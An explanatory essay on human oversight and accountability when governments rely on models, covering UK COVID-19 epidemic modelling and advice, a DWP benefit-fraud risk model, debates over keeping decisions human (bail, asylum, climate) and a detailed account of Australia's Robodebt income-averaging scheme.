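# Human oversight of government decisions that rest on AI, climate and epidemic models

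## What models do in government, and who answers for the decision

Human oversight of government decisions means that a person with the power to decide examines a computer model's output before the state acts on it, and answers for the result afterwards. A model is a set of equations or a trained program that turns data and assumptions into estimates. Governments use models to choose which benefit claims to check, answer questions from the public, judge when a lockdown is necessary and set limits on greenhouse gases. The official or minister who signs the decision has rarely built the model, so oversight depends on what other people tell them about it and on whether they have the time and standing to disagree.

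A case decision, such as whether to pay a claimant, concerns one person or organisation. A policy decision sets rules or targets for a whole population, such as a lockdown or a carbon budget (a cap on the greenhouse gases a country may emit over a fixed period). Errors in the two kinds of decision come to light differently. If an official wrongly refuses a claim, the claimant knows and can appeal with facts about their own circumstances. Nobody can appeal against a lockdown in that way, and nobody can observe what would have happened if the minister had chosen differently.

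### Kinds of model

A mechanistic model predicts outcomes by representing their causes. *Modelling that shaped the early COVID-19 pandemic response in the UK* (Brooks-Pollock, Danon and colleagues, 2021) describes epidemic models of this kind, whose equations represent how infection passes from infectious to susceptible people, with terms for the pathogen's biology, the course of the disease, the routes of transmission and human behaviour. The UK government drew on such models in spring 2021 to plan its "roadmap" out of lockdown.

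Each cause has its own term, so an analyst can change one term and rerun the model. Brooks-Pollock and colleagues do this for the proposal to relax restrictions over Christmas 2020. Suppose each infected person infects an average of two others without restrictions and 0.8 under lockdown. The growth rate is proportional to that number minus one, which is 1 on a day without restrictions and −0.2 on a lockdown day. It therefore takes five days of lockdown to undo one day of relaxation.

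A program builds a machine-learning model by fitting its rules to records of past cases. The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses one to check requests for advances from people waiting for their first payment of Universal Credit, a state benefit. DWP paid 1.4 million advances, worth £0.8 billion, in the year to March 2025. *Universal Credit Advances Model*, DWP's official record of the tool, says that it estimates the probability that a request is fraudulent. The system refers high-risk requests to an employee, who reviews the evidence and approves or declines them. The employee sees no risk score and does not know that the model made the referral. DWP also includes a control group of other requests, so that a referral is not in itself a sign of guilt. By DWP's own measure, the model is about three times as effective as random selection at finding fraud risk.

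DWP's description of this as human decision-making throughout is true only of the referred requests. According to the same record, the system approves others automatically, without a person judging them. The model also determines whose requests officials review. DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), a fairness assessment of the tool, found that it referred non-UK nationals more often than UK nationals, although officials then rejected the referred requests of both groups at equivalent rates. DWP undertook to retrain the model.

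A language model is a machine-learning model that developers train on a very large body of text and then adapt to tasks such as answering questions. New York City's MyCity chatbot, built on outside companies' models, was meant to guide business owners through local rules. In *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration*, Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues (2026) report that its answers wrongly indicated that employers could take a cut of their workers' tips. They attribute this to a lack of local testing, because the city assumed that a generally competent model would be competent in New York law. An agency that buys such a model usually cannot inspect its training. It also cannot rely on the model's explanations of its answers, because these are generated text too and may not reflect how the model produced the answers.

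Rystrøm and colleagues also describe harm from hand-coded systems, which involve no learning because programmers write every rule. Their examples include the benefit-eligibility software of Florida, Texas and California. These systems typically failed because someone had coded a rule wrongly. Rystrøm and colleagues also examined 91 prominent papers on AI in public administration and found that 31% opened with the dangers of one kind of system and then studied another. Evidence about one kind may not apply to another, so a study of how caseworkers treat a risk score does not establish how ministers treat an epidemic curve.

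### "What will happen?" and "what would happen if?"

A forecast estimates what will happen, such as how many patients hospitals will admit next week. A scenario estimates what would happen if stated assumptions held, such as how many patients hospitals would admit in March if people halved their contacts now. *Chapter 5*, the modelling chapter of a report with advice for the UK's future chief medical and scientific advisers, states that "Modelling is not forecasting."

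The line between a forecast and a scenario is harder to see in practice than in the definitions. In autumn 2020 the government's modelling committee extended current trends a few weeks ahead and found that daily hospital admissions in England could match or exceed the spring peak. This projection looked like a forecast, but it assumed no change in policy or behaviour, so it would not have been wrong if ministers had acted on it at once and admissions had stayed low. People can score a forecast against what happened, but they have to judge a scenario largely on its assumptions, which means they need to know what those were.

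A single assumption, such as how fast infections double, can greatly change an epidemic model's results. If infections double every *d* days, they grow by a factor of 2^(*t*/*d*) in *t* days. With a doubling time of three days, a week's delay multiplies infections by 2^(7/3), or about five. With a doubling time of five days the factor is 2.6, and with six days it is 2.2.

Estimates of how quickly cases were doubling differed in March 2020. On 16 March the prime minister, Boris Johnson, citing his scientific advisers, told the public that cases could double every five or six days. According to *Epidemic interventions*, an account of the modelling of that period, Imperial College's model assumed five days, while researchers at Manchester thought the European figure was closer to three. The Manchester group's paper, *Challenges in control of COVID-19* (Pellis, Scarabel and colleagues, 2021),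 put the average doubling time for unrestricted growth in Europe at about three days, with a range from 2.2 to 4.3. Across that range, a week's delay multiplies cases by three to nine.

Later estimates favour the shorter doubling time. Birch (2021), in *Science and policy in extremis*, cites retrospective modelling in which total infections in England rose from between 20,000 and 28,000 on 2 March to between 1.9 and 2.3 million on 23 March. That growth implies a doubling time of 3.1 to 3.5 days. Acting quickly also mattered because, according to Pellis and colleagues, the effect of a new restriction typically took at least nine days to show in the case counts, long enough for confirmed cases to grow eightfold.

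Climate models are conditional in the same way, over decades. The input is an emissions path, the amount of carbon dioxide and other gases the world releases each year, which depends on choices by governments and everybody else. One set of equations calculates how much carbon dioxide stays in the air after oceans and plants absorb some of it. The concentration of gases determines how much extra heat the planet retains, and further equations calculate how that heat moves through air and water, step by step, on a grid covering the globe. A single path yields a range of warming because models differ on matters such as how clouds respond, and because the climate also varies on its own. For a middle path, on which carbon dioxide emissions stay near present levels until mid-century, the 2021 assessment by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) gave a best estimate of 2.7°C above the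 late nineteenth century by 2081–2100, with a very likely range of 2.1 to 3.5°C.

### From data to decision

The IPCC, which two United Nations agencies founded in 1988, has scientists assess the published literature, and its member governments approve the summaries. It runs no climate model and does no research of its own. Epidemic advice in the UK goes through more stages, and much faster, and the COVID-19 pandemic left an unusually full record of each stage.

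The chain starts with data, which already leave some things out. From 13 March 2020, the UK told people with symptoms to stay at home and tested them only if they later needed hospital care. The daily count of confirmed cases therefore missed people who recovered at home, and it reflected infections from at least nine days earlier.

Modellers add causes and assumptions. For the roadmap, officials supplied some assumptions, such as the speed of the vaccine rollout, and modellers supplied others, such as vaccine effectiveness, which had not yet been measured. Modelling leaves out economic and social harms because, as *Chapter 5* acknowledges, an epidemic model cannot weigh them against disease. A secretariat of government scientists also changed the question, turning each policy "ask" into something modellers could compute, and then translated the results back. Brooks-Pollock and colleagues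 write that without the secretariat, the modelling committee would have been "an academic forum".

That committee was SPI-M-O, the operational arm of a standing government group on pandemic modelling. It brought together about 50 modellers from universities and Public Health England, who compared independent analyses and agreed a consensus statement. A consensus guards against the coding errors and biases of a single model. It can also hide a disagreement that a minister would want to know about, such as one between three days and five.

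SPI-M-O reported to the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE), which the government convenes in a crisis to give ministers a single source of scientific advice. SAGE adds other disciplines, including virology, clinical medicine and behavioural science. It met 105 times between January 2020 and February 2022, and more than 350 scientists contributed, according to *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C* (Hallett, 2025), the public inquiry's report on political decision-making in the pandemic. SAGE advises only on scientific matters and does not make policy. The disciplines mixed unevenly, and a co-chair of SPI-M-O told the inquiry that its links with the behavioural scientists were at first "non-existent".

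The Government Chief Scientific Adviser, Patrick Vallance, and the Chief Medical Officer for England, Chris Whitty, chaired SAGE and carried its conclusions to the prime minister. An adviser in that position judges what is relevant, and so filters what reaches the decision-maker. Birch distinguishes "normatively light" advice, which sets out what each option would do, from "normatively heavy" advice, which recommends one. He points out that even light advice involves a value judgement, because somebody chooses which options to mention.

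SAGE's minutes of 5 March 2020 are a borderline case between advice and decision. They record that "the science supports" isolating cases and their households, and later the vulnerable. SAGE recommended no other intervention. A day earlier, it had said in a paper that it was recommending no particular package of measures. Ministers who received that advice were formally free to choose, but it gave them very few options. Ministers outside London had less information. Nicola Sturgeon, then First Minister of Scotland, complained that she could not question SAGE's scientists directly, and she set up a separate Scottish advisory group partly for that reason.

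Ministers supply the authority to act and a judgment about how to weigh lives against liberty and livelihoods, neither of which a model contains. Birch shows why the Whitehall slogan "advisers advise and ministers decide" divides the work too neatly. SAGE called the choice between starting with strict measures and starting with mild ones "a political decision", yet the right answer depended partly on how each would affect the spread of the virus. When advisers step back from a question like that, the minister has to make an epidemiological judgment as well as a political one.

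Parliament comes last. It can ask questions and impose consequences, but it can examine only what reaches it. From late May 2020 the government published SAGE's minutes but kept secret those of COBR, the ministerial emergency committee. Johnson's chief adviser, Dominic Cummings, later testified that the real decisions were often made in informal meetings in Downing Street. Members of parliament could therefore read much of the science but little about how the government weighed it.

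### Four conditions for holding a person to account

Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify their conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The standard example is a minister who answers to parliament and may have to resign. Publishing documents does not by itself meet the definition, because it obliges nobody in particular to scrutinise them.

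This covers what happens after a decision. It does not ensure that the person in front of the forum had any real part in making it. Rystrøm and colleagues borrow the term "moral crumple zone" for this danger: a human takes the blame for a system over which he or she had little control. For the position of the person beforehand, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, are more useful. On their account an overseer is effective only with causal power over the system or its effects, sufficient knowledge of the situation, self-control, and fitting intentions. The first three together, they argue, amount to moral responsibility. Put into administrative terms and joined to Bovens's forum, they give four conditions for holding a named person accountable for a decision that rests on a model:

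1. Authority to decide. The person can approve, change or refuse the proposed action, and does not merely forward it.
2. Adequate information. The person knows, in time, what the estimate assumes, what it leaves out and how wrong it could be. Perfect knowledge is unnecessary; Sterz and colleagues ask for enough to do the job.
3. A real chance to choose otherwise. There is time to think, an alternative exists, and the organisation will carry it out. A stop button that does not work fails this test, and so does a workplace that routinely ignores the reviewer's objections.
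4. Someone to answer to. A particular body can demand reasons from this person and impose consequences.

The list of four conditions leaves out "fitting intentions", so a minister who wants the wrong thing can still meet all four. A court or a parliament cannot inspect motives, but as a rough substitute it can require reasons and punish bad ones.

A decision-maker can also meet some of these conditions and not others. A prime minister who works from a doubling time of five or six days when the true figure is three has authority, alternatives and a parliament to answer to, but lacks accurate information. Whoever supplied the figure should then answer for part of the decision. The DWP employee who declines an advance can answer for that refusal, but not for the pattern of referrals, which the employee cannot see. DWP's record lists a "senior responsible owner" for the tool as a whole, identified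 only by job title. *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (2025) uses the term "ethics sinks" for arrangements in which nobody is accountable, and argues that they result from design decisions and are not an inevitable effect of AI. If that is right, whoever designed such an arrangement can be asked to answer for it.

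## Choosing how much of government to leave to humans alone

Whoever designs a decision process chooses, knowingly or not, whether it will use a model. In the Federation of American Scientists' *How State Leaders Can Put People First in AI Decision-Making* (2026), Nicole Ozer and Brady Hirsch advise US state officials to settle that question first. They write that too many leaders accept claims about AI's benefits at face value and go straight to how to introduce it. Leaving a decision to people has drawbacks too, and they often fall on people who had no part in that choice.

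### Five positions

The options run from the least use of computers to the most:

1. No computer models. Officials rely on records, experience, expert opinion and hand calculation.
2. Mechanistic models but no AI. Ministers may use epidemic and climate models, but officials use no machine learning.
3. AI advises and humans decide. A system ranks or recommends, and nothing takes effect until a person has judged it.
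4. AI decides routine cases. A system issues decisions in bulk, and people handle exceptions and appeals.
5. AI decides policy. A system sets the rules or targets themselves, such as the date of a lockdown or the size of a carbon budget.

A government can leave more to humans in some decisions than in others, even within one scheme. The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), for example, automates only some approvals of benefit advances. Software without machine learning can also decide cases in bulk, as Australia's Robodebt scheme did when it raised unlawful debts against benefit recipients.

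It is hard to keep an AI tool in a purely advisory role. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason Giving Without Reasoners* (2025) describes a plan in Nevada to cut the time for a ruling on unemployment benefits from three hours to five minutes. A tool would draw on the hearing transcript and documents to recommend approving, denying or modifying the claim. A human referee would then sign or revise the recommendation, and the department would investigate any discrepancy. The referee formally decides, but five minutes leaves little time to read a transcript, and only disagreement with the tool triggers an investigation.

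Even a reviewer with plenty of time would see only the end of the process. Santoro (2026), in *Where is Accountability When Governments Deploy AI*, argues that people make the important judgments earlier, when they choose the system's objectives, data and trade-offs. He imagines a city whose system sends police to areas with many recorded incidents. More patrols produce more records, which attract more patrols, yet no single deployment looks wrong to the officer who approves it. A government that wants AI only to advise therefore has to keep people in charge of designing the system as well as approving its recommendations.

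### Climate policy without models, and without AI

A government can hardly make climate policy without any model. A carbon budget limits emissions now to hold down temperatures decades ahead, so whoever sets one needs some way to estimate how much warming those emissions will cause. Any such method is a model, even if it fits on a sheet of paper. In 1896, Svante Arrhenius calculated by hand that doubling carbon dioxide would cause five to six degrees of warming, about twice the present best estimate. A minister who refuses even that kind of calculation still has to assume something about warming to set a limit, but the assumption is not written down.

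Governments can refuse an AI decision-maker much more easily than they can do without models. Climate models estimate the effects of each emissions path. Parliaments already decide the separate questions of how much warming to accept and who should pay for the cuts, and the models still work when people make those decisions.

There is also a technical reason to keep such choices human. Huq (2020) argues in *A Right to a Human Decision* that machine learning suits decisions that officials make in large numbers, with enough past data to predict a measurable outcome, but not decisions with an ethical component. Governments set carbon budgets every few years, for a single planet, so a program cannot learn from thousands of past budgets and their results.

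Huq was writing about prediction tools, and language models have since weakened this point, because they can produce a reasoned recommendation on almost any policy without such an archive. But nobody can check that recommendation against results until decades later, and people who disagree about fairness between generations would also disagree about how well it had worked. The argument for leaving decisions to humans is easier to dispute when the decisions concern individual cases, because agencies make millions of these and can often find out later which were mistaken.

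### The case for keeping decisions human

In *The Threat of Algocracy*, Danaher argues that growing reliance on algorithms threatens the legitimacy of government decisions, even where results improve. "Algocracy" is his word for government in which algorithms structure and limit how people take part in decisions. He argues that a legitimate procedure must let people participate in it and understand it, and that relying more on algorithms reduces both participation and understanding.

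Danaher illustrates the danger with Amazon's warehouses, where an algorithm puts each item on whichever shelf has space. The workers know why the system exists, but they cannot find anything without it. He argues that citizens need more than this general understanding because the state can coerce them. People who may face a tax audit must be able to examine and criticise the factors that lead to one.

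Danaher himself gives many of the arguments on the other side. Understaffed tax agencies miss evasion that algorithms could find, which leaves less money for public services. A carefully built system might also be less biased than the officials it replaces. He concludes that resisting all use of algorithms would sacrifice too much, though he doubts that any single safeguard would preserve human participation.

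His standard also applies well beyond AI. Few citizens can follow the equations of an epidemic model, so a test of comprehension strict enough to exclude a risk score may also exclude much expert advice to ministers. Voters can still remove a minister who acts on advice they cannot follow. This power is a modest form of consent, but it requires a person to have made the decision.

In *The Rule of Algorithm and the Rule of Law*, Tasioulas (2024) develops the related claim that people should be judged by someone who can answer to them. He argues that in a proper judgment the legal reasons bring about the ruling, and that this would be missing if programs replaced judges, even if the programs' rulings matched the law as often as judges' do. A program that finds statistical patterns can be right for irrelevant reasons, like an image classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the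 picture. A justification that the program composes afterwards does not fix this, because it played no part in the decision.

A judge also takes responsibility for the ruling, and a losing party can value that even if they think the ruling is wrong. Tasioulas quotes the psychologist Mandeep Dhami, who found that the offenders she worked with preferred a human judge even though they knew a human might make more errors. The relationship between judge and citizen is also reciprocal, because both reason about the same law and must follow it.

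Defenders of AI judges answer that somebody is always responsible, because people chose the system, its data and its purpose. Tasioulas accepts this but replies that answering to everybody for a system's design differs from taking responsibility for a decision about one person. A harder objection is that real judges are often opaque and sometimes rationalise their decisions afterwards. He answers that a human court could at least do better, but that possibility is little help to a claimant whose referee has only five minutes for the case. His argument is strongest when a person contests a serious accusation and weakest when an office approves a payment that nobody disputes. Tasioulas wants governments to weigh each use separately.

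European law already contains a version of the claim. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's data protection law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. Huq tests four possible justifications for such a right and finds that none supports it in general:

- Accuracy. On tasks that both can do, machines will often make fewer errors than people.
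- Participation and giving reasons. US law, where it protects participation most strongly, mainly protects a defendant's choice of lawyer and not personal involvement for its own sake.
- Individual treatment. A program can take account of individual facts, and human officials also rely on generalisations.
- Effects on society, such as a further concentration of state power. These are real, but audits and structural reforms would address them better than a right that scattered individuals must enforce.

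Huq instead suggests a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision", meaning one that rests on sound data, meets common performance standards and respects due process, privacy and equality.

Huq's article distinguishes two kinds of evidence, and the difference matters a great deal for benefit fraud. Suppose a laptop shows a blue screen nine-tenths of the time. Its owner, who is out, can reasonably bet that the screen is blue now. A friend who walks past and sees that it is blue has a different kind of evidence, because the friend would have noticed another colour. Statistical evidence like the owner's may be good enough for a prediction, but it is a poor basis for blaming somebody for a past act, since it would look the same if they were innocent. Huq thinks this justifies only narrow objections to machine decisions. Even so, it is a reason to use a fraud score to select claims for checking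 but not to establish that a claimant cheated.

Huq's proposal is weakest where it requires the machine to be well calibrated, because he accepts that many tools governments now use are highly flawed. He retells the case of Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who lost federal housing assistance because an automated background check had flagged her in error. The mistake came to light only when one conscientious employee looked into it. Audits might have caught the general fault eventually, but Taylor needed someone with the power to look at her case. Adam-Prassl (2026) is nonetheless as sceptical as Huq, arguing in *The Right to a Human Decision* that the right "has failed on all counts", from accuracy to dignity, and that the law should not rely on a human in the loop alone to foster human agency.

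Pope Leo XIV bases the choice on what a decision affects. In a 2026 speech to AI experts at the Vatican, he said that decisions affecting life, freedom and the use of force must always remain under effective, informed and responsible human oversight, according to Arab News' *Pope warns AI agents are ‘tools, not persons’*. He added that people have a responsibility to guide AI's uses, change them and, when necessary, reject them. To put this into practice, he asked for institutions that would provide independent oversight, a way to challenge decisions and remedies for harm, according to the Associated Press' *Pope says most urgent challenge facing AI race is need for institutional*.

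Requiring human oversight still lets an official take a machine's advice, but it rules out leaving a decision about somebody's freedom to a machine. However, the best evidence against human judgment comes from exactly such decisions.

### What human judgment costs

After an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether the defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. New York law directs judges to consider only the risk that the defendant will fail to return to court. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, examined the records of 758,027 people arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013. They trained a machine-learning model to estimate that risk from details available to the judge, such as the current charge and past record, but not race. They then tested the model on cases it had not been trained on.

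Judges released 48.5% of the defendants whom the model placed in the riskiest 1%, and 56.3% of those released missed court. The judges may have known the risk and tolerated it, so Kleinberg and colleagues looked for a way to distinguish leniency from misjudgment.

Their method relies on cases being assigned to judges almost at random within a given courthouse, day of the week and year, so lenient and strict judges see similar defendants. The additional defendants whom strict judges jailed came from the whole range of predicted risk. If all judges ranked defendants correctly, those defendants would have been the riskiest of the people whom a lenient judge releases. Compared with the most lenient fifth, stricter judges jailed an extra 13.0 percentage points of defendants and reduced missed court dates by 18.7%. By jailing in order of predicted risk, they could have achieved the same reduction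 with an extra 6.3 points.

To estimate what would happen if the model ranked everybody, Kleinberg and colleagues also had to guess how jailed defendants would have behaved, based on released defendants with similar records. On that basis, the ranking would lead to 24.7% fewer missed court dates with the same number of releases, or 41.8% fewer people in jail with no more missed court dates. The paper calls these reductions in "crime", but its New York figures count only failures to appear. Some versions of the ranking would also reduce racial disparities. National records of 151,461 felony defendants, where the measure also included rearrest, showed a similar pattern.

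Kleinberg and colleagues tested whether judges decide better because they see things that are not in the file. They trained another model to imitate the judges from the file alone, and releasing defendants according to the imitation gave better results than the judges' own decisions. Whatever else influenced the judges, such as mood or a defendant's appearance, made their predictions worse on balance.

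Judges might also have aims other than getting people back to court. UChicago Crime Lab (2024) returned to the New York data with a method that allows for such aims and for information that the records lack. The method looks for choices that accurate predictions could not explain. Ashesh Rambachan, who devised it, estimates that at least 20% of the city's judges make systematic prediction mistakes, according to Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions*. This estimate is more cautious than a claim that human judgment fails in general.

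None of this shows that a machine should decide bail. Kleinberg and colleagues say that their figures do not describe a policy of letting the model decide, and that courts would surely use it as an aid. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, a digest of the study by the US Justice Department's Bureau of Justice Assistance, notes that they also simplified the judge's task by leaving aside whether to set bail and at what amount. And a ranking by risk does not determine how many missed court dates justify jailing one more person. Somebody has to decide that, and legislators or judges can do so in public.

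The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, whose views Tasioulas sets out, calls unwanted variability in judgments "noise". The same judge may decide differently on different days, and one judge may be harsher than another. Among US asylum judges who received cases at random, one admitted 5% of applicants and another 88%. Sunstein argues that an algorithm gives the same answer to the same application in January and in June.

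Sunstein admits that an algorithm can be consistently wrong and repeat the same error for everyone. The consistency he promises is also easier to get from a fixed scoring formula than from a language model, which can answer the same question differently when asked twice. Asylum authorities have other remedies, such as clearer guidelines, a second reader or published admission rates for each judge. These cost money and may work less well than an algorithm, but judges' admission rates vary so widely, from 5% to 88%, that even a partial remedy would help many applicants.

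Human decisions are slow as well. Tasioulas cites backlogs of 30 million court cases in India and 100 million in Brazil, and observes that voters seldom reward spending on courts. For someone who waits years for a hearing, the alternative to a machine's decision may be no decision at all. In *A Right to a Better Decision*, published in The Regulatory Review, the administrative lawyer Cary Coglianese takes Huq's lesson to be that people should have a right to better decisions, whether humans or machines make them.

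Whether a machine decides better than a person is easy to measure when everybody agrees on the aim, as with missed court dates, and much harder in a dispute over whether to take a child into care. Solove and Matsumi (2023), in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, object that the flaws of human decision-makers do not show that machines would improve on them, because decisions about people involve special emotional and moral considerations. The objection has more force in child protection than in scheduling a court appearance. It does not shorten queues, however, so those who rely on it should offer the people waiting some other plan, such as more judges.

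Governments also feel pressure from competitors. If one state issues permits in minutes, businesses in the next will ask why theirs take months. The United Arab Emirates already plans to run much of its government on AI agents. Such competition is a good reason to automate clerical work and perhaps simple approvals, but a poor reason to hand over contested cases or policy, where a fast mistake gives a country no advantage. Nathalie Smuha, in I-CONnect's *AI, the Rule of Law and Algorithmic Rule by Law*, warns that officials who rely on algorithms tend to put efficiency above human rights and administrative justice. Competition would strengthen that tendency. According to the "gradual disempowerment" argument, many steps toward automation, each sensible by itself, could leave people with little influence over their institutions.

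### What officials and citizens accept

Government use of AI has grown alongside public unease about it. Ozer and Hirsch cite a 2024 survey in which 59% of US state and local government employees said their agency had made an AI application available. They also report deep concern about AI's effects among people across the political spectrum. Both findings are compatible with several of the five positions, because an employee who drafts letters with AI has not necessarily agreed to let it refuse benefits, and a citizen who worries about AI may still want a quick answer on a tax refund.

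Courts distinguish more sharply between uses of AI. In *Commentary on John Tasioulas, The Rule of Algorithm*, Stern (2024), an appeal judge in New South Wales, finds that most jurisdictions are willing to use AI to widen access to justice and make administration more efficient, but strongly believe that it should not replace a judge's decision, at least for now.

Coglianese expects that the public's preference for human decisions may in time give way to calls for decisions by AI. The offenders in Dhami's study are small but telling evidence against this, because they wanted a human to decide even though they knew a human would make more errors. A poll on trust in AI that doesn't mention the delays or errors of either humans or AI reveals much less about what people would accept.

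### When refusing is reasonable

Those offenders chose at their own risk, but a government chooses for other people, so its refusal of AI needs to meet stricter conditions. The public should know roughly what losses the refusal causes, the government should be able to reverse it, and the losses should not fall on people who have no say.

A popular decision to reject an AI tool can still harm people, as the case of Flint, Michigan, shows. In 2018, Huq recounts, the city stopped using a highly effective machine-learning tool for locating defective water pipes. Under community pressure, it went back to having people decide where to look, and they found defective pipes at a far lower rate. Although the city could resume using the tool at any time, a household with an undiscovered bad pipe could not undo months of drinking from it, and the children there had no vote. A council that wanted to respect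 residents' distrust could at least have published both success rates before it decided.

Refusing even advice from a model in bail decisions fails the same conditions. Most voters will never learn that ranking defendants differently might jail two-fifths fewer people, and those in jail have little political influence. A state can change the policy later, but it cannot give back the time people spent in jail. Letting a model advise while a judge decides and gives reasons would respect the pope's rule and might secure much of the gain. How much depends on whether judges use the advice well, which experiments on human reviewers can test.

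An asylum decision may put a life at risk and often depends on what happened to one person in the past, so there are strong grounds for leaving it to someone who can hear the applicant and answer for the result. But if a government does so and tolerates outcomes that depend on which judge hears the case, the applicants bear the consequences, and they cannot vote. The government can make its refusal to use a model defensible by measuring how much judges' decisions vary and paying for second readers.

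Refusing to let AI set carbon budgets easily meets the conditions. The government can still use its climate models and take advice from AI, and a later parliament can reverse the decision. Refusing to use climate models meets none of the conditions, because nobody could estimate the harm without a model, much of the resulting warming would last for centuries, and most of the people living with it would not have been born when the minister decided.

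Automating can also be harder to reverse than waiting, because a government that has dismissed its experienced officials may be unable to go back. Tasioulas warns that people who no longer make real decisions lose the skill of judging, and with it the ability to criticise what the machine does. An agency that lets AI decide routine cases can preserve that skill by regularly giving officials a share of those cases to decide unaided.

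## Keeping administration from becoming wholly automated

A decision is wholly automated if it takes effect without a person having judged it. Agencies tend to reach that point gradually, and can do so without anyone having decided that they should. Officials who once used computer matches to choose which cases to investigate start treating the matches themselves as the evidence, and deal only with the people who object. Australia's Robodebt scheme made this change between 2014 and 2016. A royal commission, a public inquiry that can compel witnesses, later traced the change almost email by email.

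### How Robodebt removed the official

Australians on income support report their earnings each fortnight, and by law their benefit for that fortnight depends on those earnings. Employers told the tax office only what they had paid over a longer period, often a whole year. The Department of Human Services, which paid the benefits, had long compared the two sets of figures.

*RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), which reproduces the overview of the commission's report, describes how officials used to handle a mismatch. Each year they selected the roughly 20,000 files with the largest discrepancies and the strongest likelihood of overpayment. A compliance officer read each file and contacted the recipient. If that did not explain the discrepancy, the officer required the employer to supply detailed pay records, and the department could raise a debt only after that.

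Robodebt kept the comparison and dropped the investigation. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), a later investigation of six people involved, sets out the process:

1. The department took a person's pay for the year from tax office data.
2. The system divided it evenly among the year's fortnights.
3. Where the average exceeded what the person had reported for a fortnight, the system treated the difference as undeclared income.
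4. The department invited the person to prove otherwise.
5. If the person did not, the department demanded repayment.

The fourth step mainly moved the work of investigating from officials to recipients, though it looks like a safeguard. The letters asked about pay from as long as five years earlier, although the department's website had told people to keep payslips for six months. The designers left the compliance team's telephone number off the letters so that people would have to respond online. Someone who had moved and never saw the letter got a debt, just like someone who had no answer to it.

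After a limited release to about 1,000 people, the department began sending 20,000 notices a week in September 2016. It had once reviewed that many files in a year. By late January 2017 it had raised debts from averaged earnings against 99,404 people, 76% of those who had gone through the online system. Murray, Cheong and Paterson (2023), in *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt*, quote the commission's finding that there was "no meaningful human intervention in the calculation and notification of debts" in this phase. The software applied fixed rules, and the commission called it "extremely rigid", according to iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*.

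### How averaging creates a debt

Suppose someone earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses the job and lives on benefits for the other half, truthfully reporting no earnings. Their pay for the year is 13 × A$2,000 = A$26,000. Averaged over the year's 26 fortnights, that is A$1,000 a fortnight.

| | First 13 fortnights (working) | Last 13 fortnights (on benefits) |
|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings | A$2,000 | A$0 |
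| Averaged earnings | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Apparent undeclared income | none, as no benefit claimed | A$1,000 |

Suppose a simplified benefit pays A$500 a fortnight, less 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100. The system would conclude that the person was overpaid by A$450 each fortnight. Over 13 fortnights that comes to A$5,850, and the scheme's 10% penalty raises the debt to A$6,435, although the person owes nothing.

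Averaging a year's income overstates earnings in lean fortnights by as much as it understates them in good ones. These errors cancel out over the year, but the resulting errors in benefits do not, because people claim benefits in the lean fortnights. The method is therefore accurate for people with steady pay and tends to err against everyone else. The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* points out that students were badly placed because the tax year and the academic year do not coincide.

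If the employer in the example had given the exact dates of the job, the system would have spread the A$26,000 over the 13 working fortnights and found nothing wrong. But employers only had to give the financial year, and often they gave nothing more precise.

Human Services knew before Robodebt's launch that averages were unreliable. The Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023) cites a 2014 Human Services analysis in which just over 95% of debts calculated by averaging differed from the amount officials calculated by hand. That figure counts differences of any size, so it does not mean that 95% of people owed nothing.

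The government eventually refunded A$746 million to some 381,000 people and wrote off debts of A$1.751 billion. *Accountability and justice*, a paper that argued for the royal commission, estimates that the scheme raised illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people. The government had budgeted for savings of A$4.772 billion, but it saved an estimated A$406 million and spent A$971 million running the scheme and winding it back, a net loss of A$565 million. The commission heard from the mothers of two young men affected by the scheme who had died by suicide, and it was confident there had been other such deaths.

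### Who could have stopped it

Stopping Robodebt required someone who knew that income averaging was unlawful and had the power to end it. For four years, few people had both the knowledge and the power, and some who had the power avoided finding out whether averaging was lawful.

Lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefit law, advised in late 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with the legislation. In February 2015 Scott Morrison, then the social services minister, signed a brief that said the law would need to change. The proposal that went to a cabinet committee the next month did not mention averaging and gave an assurance that the way of assessing income would stay the same. The commission found that Morrison allowed the proposal to mislead cabinet, because he did not ask why the legal position had apparently changed.

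Officials then tried the method by hand on 2,600 people. About 60% never responded, a much higher share than assumed in the budget, but a written brief on the results did not reach the head of Human Services. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, warned her superiors in 2016 that the process did not collect the information needed to calculate a debt. In January 2017 she wrote to the head of the department, who in the commission's judgment failed to engage with her concerns.

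By then the newspapers were running many stories about people whose debts were demonstrably wrong. Alan Tudge, the human services minister, responded by requiring a manual step before the system calculated a debt from an average. This put a person back into the process but didn't change the averaging method. Over the next three financial years, the department still used averaging for between about 52% and 66% of debts, according to the Attorney-General's Department.

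The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the government, had perhaps the best opportunity to intervene. Social Services first withheld its 2014 legal advice from him, then handed it over with a false explanation. In April 2017 he reported that the system's rules reflected the law, and ministers cited his report to rebut later critics.

Members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal ruled several times that an average could not by itself prove a debt. Human Services corrected the individual cases but neither appealed nor changed its method. The tribunal did not publish these rulings, so few outsiders heard of them. In August 2018 a law firm told Social Services in a draft advice that averaging was not permissible, but nobody asked for a final version or acted on the draft.

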